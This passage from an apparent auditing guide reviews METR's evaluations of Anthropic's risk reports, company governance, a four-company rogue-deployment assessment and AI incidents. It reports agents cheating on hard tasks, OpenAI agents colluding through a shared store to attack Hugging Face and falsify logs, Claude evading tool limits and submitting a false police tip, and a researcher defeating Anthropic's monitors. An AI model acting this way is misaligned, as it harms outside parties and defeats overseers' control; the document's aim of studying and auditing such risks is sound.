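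The May review was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development, but METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including its own research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used its models. Anthropic published only a summary of the survey, and METR found weaknesses in it.

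Surveys of this kind are hard to interpret even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose engineers report that AI makes them five times faster, but they mean only at writing code. If coding takes half of a project's time and nothing else speeds up, the whole project takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 60% as long, so it goes about 1.7 times faster. A reader needs to know the exact question, how many people answered it and how the company chose them.

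METR recommends the original version of its May review over the later one because the original covers the report as Anthropic first submitted it. Auditors should also judge a report as first submitted, because later corrections improve the report but can't show that the company had good reasons when it made its decisions.

### October 2026: the same conclusion for a different reason

Anthropic's 186-page report of August 2026 covered February to July. It raised the rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, noted the change.

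Anthropic made its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, most of which concern the models' abilities, their aims or the safeguards around them. The main claim about abilities is that the models are probably not hiding any strong ones. The claims about aims include one that severe, undetected misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely. Anthropic also expected safeguards such as monitoring and sandboxing to stop much of the harm a model might try to cause.

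Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this part of the report for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

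Someone who reads only the verdict could mistake this for an endorsement. The reason behind the verdict also makes agreement about the models of July 2026 weak evidence about their successors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims and a 1% chance that a model with such aims could act on them without being stopped. The risk is then 0.1%. If the second figure is 50% for the next model and nothing else changes, the risk is 5%.

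Another thing to look for is how a report combines lines of evidence. In its argument about aims, Anthropic supported "very unlikely" with four: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it had trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. Each alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. For example, if the odds that a model is misaligned start at 1 to 4 (a 20% chance), three independent pieces of evidence that each divide the odds by three would lower them to 1 to 108, or about 0.9%. If all three depend on the model failing to recognise a test, they may count as one, which would lower the odds only to 1 to 12, or nearly 8%. Anthropic disclosed evaluation awareness as a limitation of its report. An auditor would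 want to know how strong the case would be if the models usually recognised tests.

Readers don't know which withheld examples made METR rate Anthropic's monitoring lower than the public evidence would suggest, but omissions can have this effect even when every sentence in a public report is true. Suppose a public report describes 20 incidents, of which monitoring caught 18, and the private version adds ten more, of which monitoring caught four. The apparent catch rate is 90% in the public report and 73% in the private one.

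Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment and included the result. A model with hidden aims would have a reason to approve a report that found none, so Claude's approval is very weak evidence that the report is right. Claude could still help by pointing out specific errors, because people could check them.

### November 2026: "not yet by a factor of 2"

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of two documents it released that day about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two judgments are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger.

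In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

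Anthropic's sentence was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2 and the company suspected that the true figure was lower. But it described the evidence poorly, because a reader couldn't tell whether the estimate was 1.97 or 1.3. When a report states only whether a result is above or below a threshold, the auditor should ask for the estimate and its range.

The second document was METR's wider assessment of the acceleration. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

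Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress by combining scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number had grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

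Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but that it lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models.

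News coverage left out much of this caution. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the finding covered only well-specified tasks. These tasks have clear answers, and results on them may not carry over well to messier work. Most people will read only the one-sentence version of a finding, so an auditor should write it with as much care as the report.

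### What a redaction does to a conclusion

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's November assessment because it believed the confidential details could help competitors move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The public evidence is therefore mostly an index that gives 1.1 under one analysis and 2.9 under another. From that alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that progress had sped up, but could hardly tell by how much. To accept "about twice", the reader has to trust METR's interpretation of evidence it couldn't show. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine them. Outside experts would be most useful on this kind of question, but they can't see the material.

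Other redactions have done much less damage. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred in the text. METR judged the redactions by their scope, their stated justification, the balance between secrecy and openness, and whether they affected any disagreement. It found them reasonable, and Anthropic took its suggestion to add a summary of some removed details about how the models compared. The redactions in METR's evaluation of GPT-5 did not affect its conclusions. Lucas Sato, who answered questions about the evaluation online, listed them as details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report.

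The amount of text removed is a poor measure of how much a redaction misleads readers. A few missing examples made Anthropic's monitoring look better to readers in August than it did to METR, while removing pages of training details might not change a reader's judgment. A reviewer who has seen both versions should state whether the redactions made the company's case look stronger or weaker. The company could also agree to publish the redacted evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

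### OpenAI, Google and HubSpot

METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 to November 2026, but no comparable review of a report by OpenAI or Google. METR's published work on OpenAI has more often involved testing. Before GPT-5's release, for example, METR used AI to read the model's reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Such testing produces evidence that a document review can't, but it doesn't examine the company's overall argument that its systems are safe. The Midas Project complained that such arguments were missing for OpenAI's latest models.

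OpenAI has sought criticism of its methods. In October 2025, METR published a summary of its recommendations on OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and of what OpenAI did in response. Reviewing an experiment's design can be more useful than reviewing the report because the company may still have time to change the experiment.

An auditor reviewing Google's model cards should check whether each was published before the public could use the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental version in March 2025 and published the first model card some weeks later. A card published after release can't help the first users decide whether to trust the model. METR's report on agents inside four companies is a better starting point for comparing Google with Anthropic than each company's own documents, because both took part in the same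 exercise, along with OpenAI and Meta.

HubSpot's documents on Breeze give a reviewer far less information. They don't include the method or results of its penetration test, so almost every row of the table based on STREAM would be blank. The auditor should record that the claim can't be assessed, not that Breeze is unsafe.

HubSpot might be able to fix this in two pages by naming the model in use on a given date, listing the default permissions, and reporting how many attacks were tried through contact forms and how many succeeded, with approval on and off. It could cite OpenAI's system card for the underlying model, but only HubSpot can describe the agent its customers configure.

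### The cost of writing a detailed report

The most serious objection to these reviews is that companies that disclose more expose themselves to more criticism. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey, monitoring and wording because Anthropic had shared them. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automated filters, that it uses against chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists further admissions, including considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning and an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and credits Anthropic for volunteering alarming facts.

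A competitor with the same problems and a ten-page system card would have given critics almost nothing to quote. November's headlines were about Anthropic's acceleration, but METR had published no acceleration figure for OpenAI or Google. If customers and regulators conclude that Anthropic is the most dangerous of the three, other companies will learn to disclose less in their safety reports.

The objection is right about the incentive, but that is a reason to change how people grade reports. METR already helps by giving separate grades, so a company can score well for its information and badly for its reasoning. An auditor who compares developers should also treat an undisclosed test result as worse than a disclosed mediocre one, and show which results each company left out. A comparison table would then list Anthropic's classifier gap beside "not reported" for any competitor that doesn't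 disclose whether its filters work.

Detailed reports also help people outside the company that writes them. Cotra describes researchers at AI companies who read competitors' system cards and risk reports to learn how those companies handle practical problems such as monitoring, but who often find too little detail to help much. A reviewer can explicitly credit a method that others could copy.

Auditors should still review a candid report as strictly as any other. Anthropic chose what to disclose, and the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" appeared in one of the most detailed reports any AI company had published. Cotra argues that no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. A missing answer can be harder to notice in a 186-page report than in a ten-page one, so the auditor should write down the questions before opening the report.

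## Examining how a company manages risk inside

A company can describe its agent's faults accurately in a safety report and release the agent anyway. An auditor can check whether managers act on what they know by tracing a past decision from the first warning to the outcome.

Suppose an engineer discovers on a Thursday that a new version of the expense agent sometimes submits claims without asking, and the company plans to launch it on Monday. The auditor would ask whom the engineer told, whether that person could delay the launch, and what they decided. Launching on Monday might still be defensible if, for example, someone had switched off automatic submission first, but the company should be able to show who decided to launch and why.

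### Records to ask for

Managers usually have a good answer to questions like these, so the auditor should also ask for the record that would prove it.

| Question | Record that would prove the answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns each risk? | A dated register with one named person for each risk, and the decisions that person made | The owner is a whole department, or has left the company |
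| Who can stop a launch? | Release approvals, including refusals and delays | Someone overruled a refusal without giving a reason |
| What triggers escalation? | Written triggers, the events that met them, and how long each took to reach a decision-maker | An event met a trigger but the news never left the team |
| Who approves and watches internal use? | A list of internal models with dates of approval and first use, and the monitoring logs | Staff used a model before anyone approved it |
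| Can staff raise concerns safely? | Concerns raised, the company's replies, exit agreements, and what later happened to the people who spoke up | A large company has received no concerns at all |
| Did past decisions follow the rules? | The policy in force on the day, and the papers for a sample of decisions | Managers wrote the approvals after the event |

If the records show that an approver has never refused a launch, the approver may have seen only good ones, or may lack the power to refuse in practice. The auditor could ask engineers which launches they had expected the approver to stop, then read the documents for those launches.

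The auditor should also choose which decisions to examine. If a company broke its rules in 20 of its last 200 release decisions, a random sample of 20 would include at least one breach about 89% of the time. A sample that the company picked might include none.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Under the current version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, internal experts draft each risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. After that decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that can elect directors, receive the report and the internal criticism.

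Anthropic's board and trust must approve a report themselves only if "marginal risk", the argument that the company's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose, plays a major role in the decision to proceed. Executives who wanted to avoid a board vote would therefore have a reason to understate the argument's role. An auditor could check for this by comparing the final report with earlier drafts and internal criticism. METR received an internal review of this kind when it examined Anthropic's February report.

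The trust is also weaker than its place in the policy suggests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An auditor should therefore ask whether anyone could stop a launch that Anthropic's founders wanted.

Anthropic has promised to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed in public. If staff began to use a model on 1 March, the company made its determination on 15 April and the analysis appeared on 15 May, Anthropic would have kept its promise even though staff had used the model for 75 days without a public analysis. The auditor therefore needs to know when staff first used the model and when the first evidence of the greater risk appeared.

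Anthropic's August report has a section on the review before internal deployment and an appendix on how the company monitors internal use. Some of the monitoring happens after an agent has acted, while other controls can block an action. To check how much activity the monitoring covers, an auditor could draw a random sample of computing jobs from billing records and look for each one in the monitoring logs, since the billing records would probably include jobs that the monitoring missed.

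Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report a suspected breach anonymously and choose among several recipients. The company promises to investigate, to protect the person who reported from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter. It also promises that no employment or exit agreement will stop people from raising safety concerns in public. An auditor can check this last promise by reading the signed agreements. With the board's permission, the auditor could also submit a test report to see who receives it and how long a reply takes. Retaliation is harder to detect, because there may be only a few identifiable people who made reports, and any of them could have missed a promotion for other reasons. Former employees may speak more freely about it.

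The July version of the policy also requires Anthropic to share the complete risk report with at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to circulate widely as the company grows. That is reasonable, but Anthropic also relies on employees who see the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much, and fewer employees can now do so.

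About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance with its safety policy. The review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". It can catch clear breaches, such as the evaluations Anthropic admitted completing three days late in the policy's first year, which anyone could confirm by comparing the due date with the completion date. It would not catch a decision in which everyone completed the required paperwork but ignored the evidence.

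### METR's assessment of four companies

To judge how risky internal deployment is, an outsider needs to examine the models and the company's controls together. METR did this for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which was the first of its kind across several companies.

METR examined the agents that the four companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It asked whether those agents could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was improving.

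METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information.

METR organised its evidence as a detective might, under means, motive and opportunity.

**Means.** METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' own information to judge what the agents could do. It found that agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when they could easily check their progress, as in rewriting a program or finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting how an opponent would respond. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an explanatory programme from a careers organisation, gives the example of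 Claude Opus 4.7, which made nothing in any of four attempts when given four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible.

A METR researcher also compiled 32 strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, half of which were effective, and asked Anthropic's best internal models to identify the effective ones. The models scored near chance, which suggests they judge such strategies poorly, but 32 examples is a small sample. If a model judged each strategy once and got 16 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

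To assess motive, METR looked mainly at incidents and at how agents behaved on hard tasks. It gave little weight to standard tests of a model's tendencies or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once it was hard enough. Another agent, told to make a program faster, disabled the timer.

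Developers' system cards report much less cheating, and 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to task difficulty, since agents cheat most when a task is very hard or impossible. An auditor who gives the expense agent only legible receipts would therefore miss most of this behaviour. The auditor should include some illegible receipts to see whether the agent invents an amount.

Inventing an amount is very different from running a secret set of agents. 80,000 Hours connects the two by pointing out that agents usually work with limited computing power, so taking more could help them finish a task. In one case, an agent's assigned account with another AI model ran out of credit, so the agent found a free model online and used that. The connection is plausible, but METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario. There is much stronger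 evidence that agents have a motive to take resources for the task at hand than that they have a motive to take control.

**Opportunity.** The most advanced models had to reason in written language to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning had a good chance of noticing a plan. METR inferred this reliance on written reasoning from information about the models' design and tests of how well they performed without it. The companies' monitors had caught many real instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and people could disable or fool them.

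The most direct evidence came from David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. Rein got past the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the misbehavior almost immediately if they had also checked Rein's notes and brainstorming, as they would check a model's reasoning. Rein estimated that if a model kept misbehaving, Anthropic would catch it within days, or at most weeks. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws within a day of its discovery.

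METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. But it judged that they could not have hidden one of significant size from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. 80,000 Hours left out "plausibly" in its summary, which makes METR sound more certain than it was.

The reassuring part of the conclusion is probably more out of date than the alarming part, because it rested largely on the agents' poor judgement in February and March 2026, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

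### Why METR assessed companies instead of models

METR had already argued that testing a model shortly before its release misses the risks from staff who use it earlier. Such a test also can't measure opportunity, which depends on the company's permissions and monitoring. The same model could be fairly safe at a company where two people must approve access to model weights and much more dangerous at one where a single employee's account is enough. According to 80,000 Hours, as of May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI required approval from two people, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta had no publicly known rule of this kind.

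California's transparency law covers models that developers use internally, so 80,000 Hours overstates the gap in regulation when it argues that the laws in California, New York and the EU cover models only once they go on sale. But the summaries that developers send California are confidential, so the public still depends on voluntary assessments like METR's.

A periodic assessment does not cover changes made after its window closes. If a company had started using a much stronger model on 17 March, the day after METR's window closed, the report published two months later would not have covered it. Companies could reduce this problem by agreeing to an extra assessment whenever they give a substantially more capable model access to internal systems.

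METR disclosed other limits of the pilot. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then left. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions, and it did not mention some interesting supporting details that the companies removed. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

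METR said that it needs good working relationships with the companies, and that this influenced the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. These compromises probably matter less for the main conclusion, which was unflattering to the companies, than for judging which company was worst. Rein worked only at Anthropic, so METR had much less direct evidence about weaknesses in the other three companies' monitoring.

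The assessment also left out most of what an auditor of the expense agent would want to know. It covered rogue deployments inside four large companies, so it provides little evidence about harm to customers or about whether managers at those companies followed their own approval rules.

### Anthropic's threshold decision of November 2026

A capability threshold is useful only if crossing it changes what a company does. Anthropic provided a test of this on 10 November 2026, when it disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

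Under its policy, Anthropic can meet that threshold in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, compared with both the rate it would predict without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

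Doubling the rate of progress means achieving two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so reaching the threshold would take roughly an 81-fold increase in one year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

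Anthropic revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date covered by its August risk report. Under the new wording, steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if it would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says the aim is to capture the point at which AI research becomes self-reinforcing.

The company's position then changed quickly, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, showed by comparing three versions of its stock market filing:

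- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current models.

The day before the last filing, Anthropic had stated in the system card for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's pace. METR had reported on 5 November that the company might already have crossed the threshold by July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not.

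It is sensible for a company to act on an expected acceleration, because test scores show one only after the research behind it has taken place, and waiting for proof would mean acting too late. But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check than test scores. The filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR's assessment also omits the company's forecasts for future models because Anthropic redacted them. An auditor would need the forecast, its date, the names of the people who approved it, and any earlier forecasts, to see how accurate those had been.

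### What followed

At this threshold, according to its policy, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems, and systematically test its models' behaviour. It also plans to find weaknesses in its own safeguards more effectively than its bug bounty participants do, and to publish risk reports on all this work with outside review.

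At least one of these measures came before the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of its past safety goals, the company set a goal in February of outperforming its bug bounties and completed it on 6 October, five weeks before it announced that it had met the threshold. This was good work, finished almost three months early, but an auditor can't count it as something the threshold caused.

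The policy does not require a pause at this point. The original 2023 version did commit Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 the company replaced that commitment with more flexible responses. One executive argued that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

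The current policy still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The announcement of 10 November makes this promise relevant, but it might be very hard to trigger. Anthropic would need clear evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, and it concedes in the policy that it will often lack such information.

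The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research, but Anthropic met that threshold through its expected rate of progress and did not name a model. It could therefore argue that it has no highly capable model and that the promise to delay does not yet apply. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, so an auditor should ask for that officer's written interpretation and check that it was written before any decision that depends on it.

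In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. On 19 November, Techkoll's Swedish article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy and that the Future of Life Institute had criticised the company for racing towards AI that can improve itself. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reported that by 28 November Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion and was losing allies in the safety movement.

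None of this shows that Anthropic delayed a launch or a training run because of the threshold, and it had strong commercial reasons not to delay. The threshold was meant to warn of self-improving AI, which the company was also promising its investors. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as Anthropic making self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

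In September, Cotra noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. An auditor inside Anthropic could find out whether the threshold had a similar effect by comparing the schedule of training runs, internal deployments and releases on 9 November with the schedule a month later, then asking who changed each date and why. If no date, budget or permission had changed, the auditor could report that the threshold had so far led to a disclosure but had not changed any decisions.

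## Using incidents as evidence

Incidents can expose failures that nobody thought to test for. They also involve real systems and staff who don't know that anyone will study their response. In a planned test, a model may recognise that it is being tested and engineers may know that auditors are visiting, so both may behave differently than usual.

If an expense agent emails an employee's receipts to a stranger during normal use, an auditor can find out whether an alert reached anyone, how long the agent kept running and when the company told the employee. But the auditor can't tell from one leak how often such failures happen, so they still need a test that someone can repeat many times.

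### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own (*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*). The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

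OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal store of software.

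About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack to find out how ExploitGym scored their work. They had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but expected an automated grader to read the record of their actions and reject any answer not obtained as instructed. OpenAI used no such grader, so submitting the answers would have earned full marks.

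More than 90% of 533 agents that were already using the message board joined the attack once it was under way. METR found that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts, and all of these entries were small, obvious experiments.

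In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated grader, but never wrote that they wanted to fool people. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents will harm outsiders to pass a test, but much weaker evidence that they were trying to escape human control.

### Six kinds of record

An investigator needs more than the agents' own activity. The table gives an example of each kind of record from this incident.

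| Record | What it helps to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | What the agents did, and in what order | The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI |
| Model reasoning | What the agents knew and wanted | Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task |
| Settings | Which safeguards were on | OpenAI had deliberately switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test |
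| Alerts | When staff could first have known | On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic caused an outage, which led to a security investigation |
| Timeline of the response | Who decided what, and on what information | OpenAI approved a restart of its experiments on 7 July |
| Public statements | Whether the company was prompt and accurate | OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack of 11 July |

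OpenAI's managers would find the alerts and the timeline hardest to explain. By 26 June, agents had gained administrator access to the software store and were already leaving messages in it. After the outage, OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on the flaw and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which OpenAI says erased every earlier message. It approved the restart the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were sending messages again.

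It is still unclear whether the people who approved the restart knew about the first message board, because METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its internal investigation. They may have known and accepted a risk that turned out badly. Otherwise, either the security investigation had missed the most important fact or nobody had told them about it. The fresh copy also destroyed evidence. A company can avoid that by saving a copy of the affected system before repairing it, and an auditor can check whether the company's incident procedure requires this.

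An investigator can list a company's public statements by date and compare each one with internal messages from the same day to see whether the company told people what it knew. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, five days before OpenAI identified the agents as its own. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. A company may need time to establish the facts before it discloses them.

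### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI and METR agreed on the terms on 29 July. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, from the day a model first gained administrator access to the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July, so its findings mainly describe the final week.

METR planned to spend two days on site but spent six there over three visits. At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way would make attackers look more common than they were. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen only because the agent in each had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

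METR then tested whether this collection was complete. It sampled 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many transcripts were missing small pieces. Any auditor who has to rely on a company's selection of records can use the same check if two sets of records describe the same events.

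The investigators also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. Securing a dangerous model this way is sensible, but it prevented METR from testing whether the agents would have behaved differently if their tasks had been possible to complete or their instructions clearer.

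Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. It used about $400,000 of free credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description, and the model summarising the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

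METR states at the top of the report that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". OpenAI did limit the report to thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in METR's private version, and removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. METR's statement is useful, but it covers only the questions METR was allowed to answer. METR also disclosed that it worried the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

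At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main organisers of the attack. METR thinks an outside process ended them but doesn't know which one, so nobody can say how far they would have got otherwise.

The largest gap is just after the period OpenAI chose to cover. In August, at the security conference Black Hat, OpenAI said that by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over part of its own infrastructure. The commentary *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* considers this far more serious than the attack on Hugging Face. This access also affects how reliable METR's evidence is, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, when agents might already have been able to edit it. METR thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. The period makes sense for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but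 it is too short for judging whether OpenAI could control its agents that month.

### Anthropic reports on itself

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unwanted behaviour by Claude. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributed most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction that blocks a task instead of stopping.

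Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It left out the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and the organisations had also asked not to be named. These are good reasons, but the omissions leave readers with little to check.

The Philadelphia police have spoken publicly about one case. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form on a police website, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates Anthropic's call to the police to 7 October, 81 days later. The police had known nothing about the incident and complained about the delay, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model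 Submitted a Bogus Tip*.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that when police looked for the tip, they found it marked as spam, and that nobody had forwarded it to them. "Minimal" is a fair description of the harm. But no Anthropic safeguard kept the tip from detectives, and a more convincing tip might have sent them after an innocent person. Auditors should grade an incident by the harm it could easily have caused as well as the harm it did cause.

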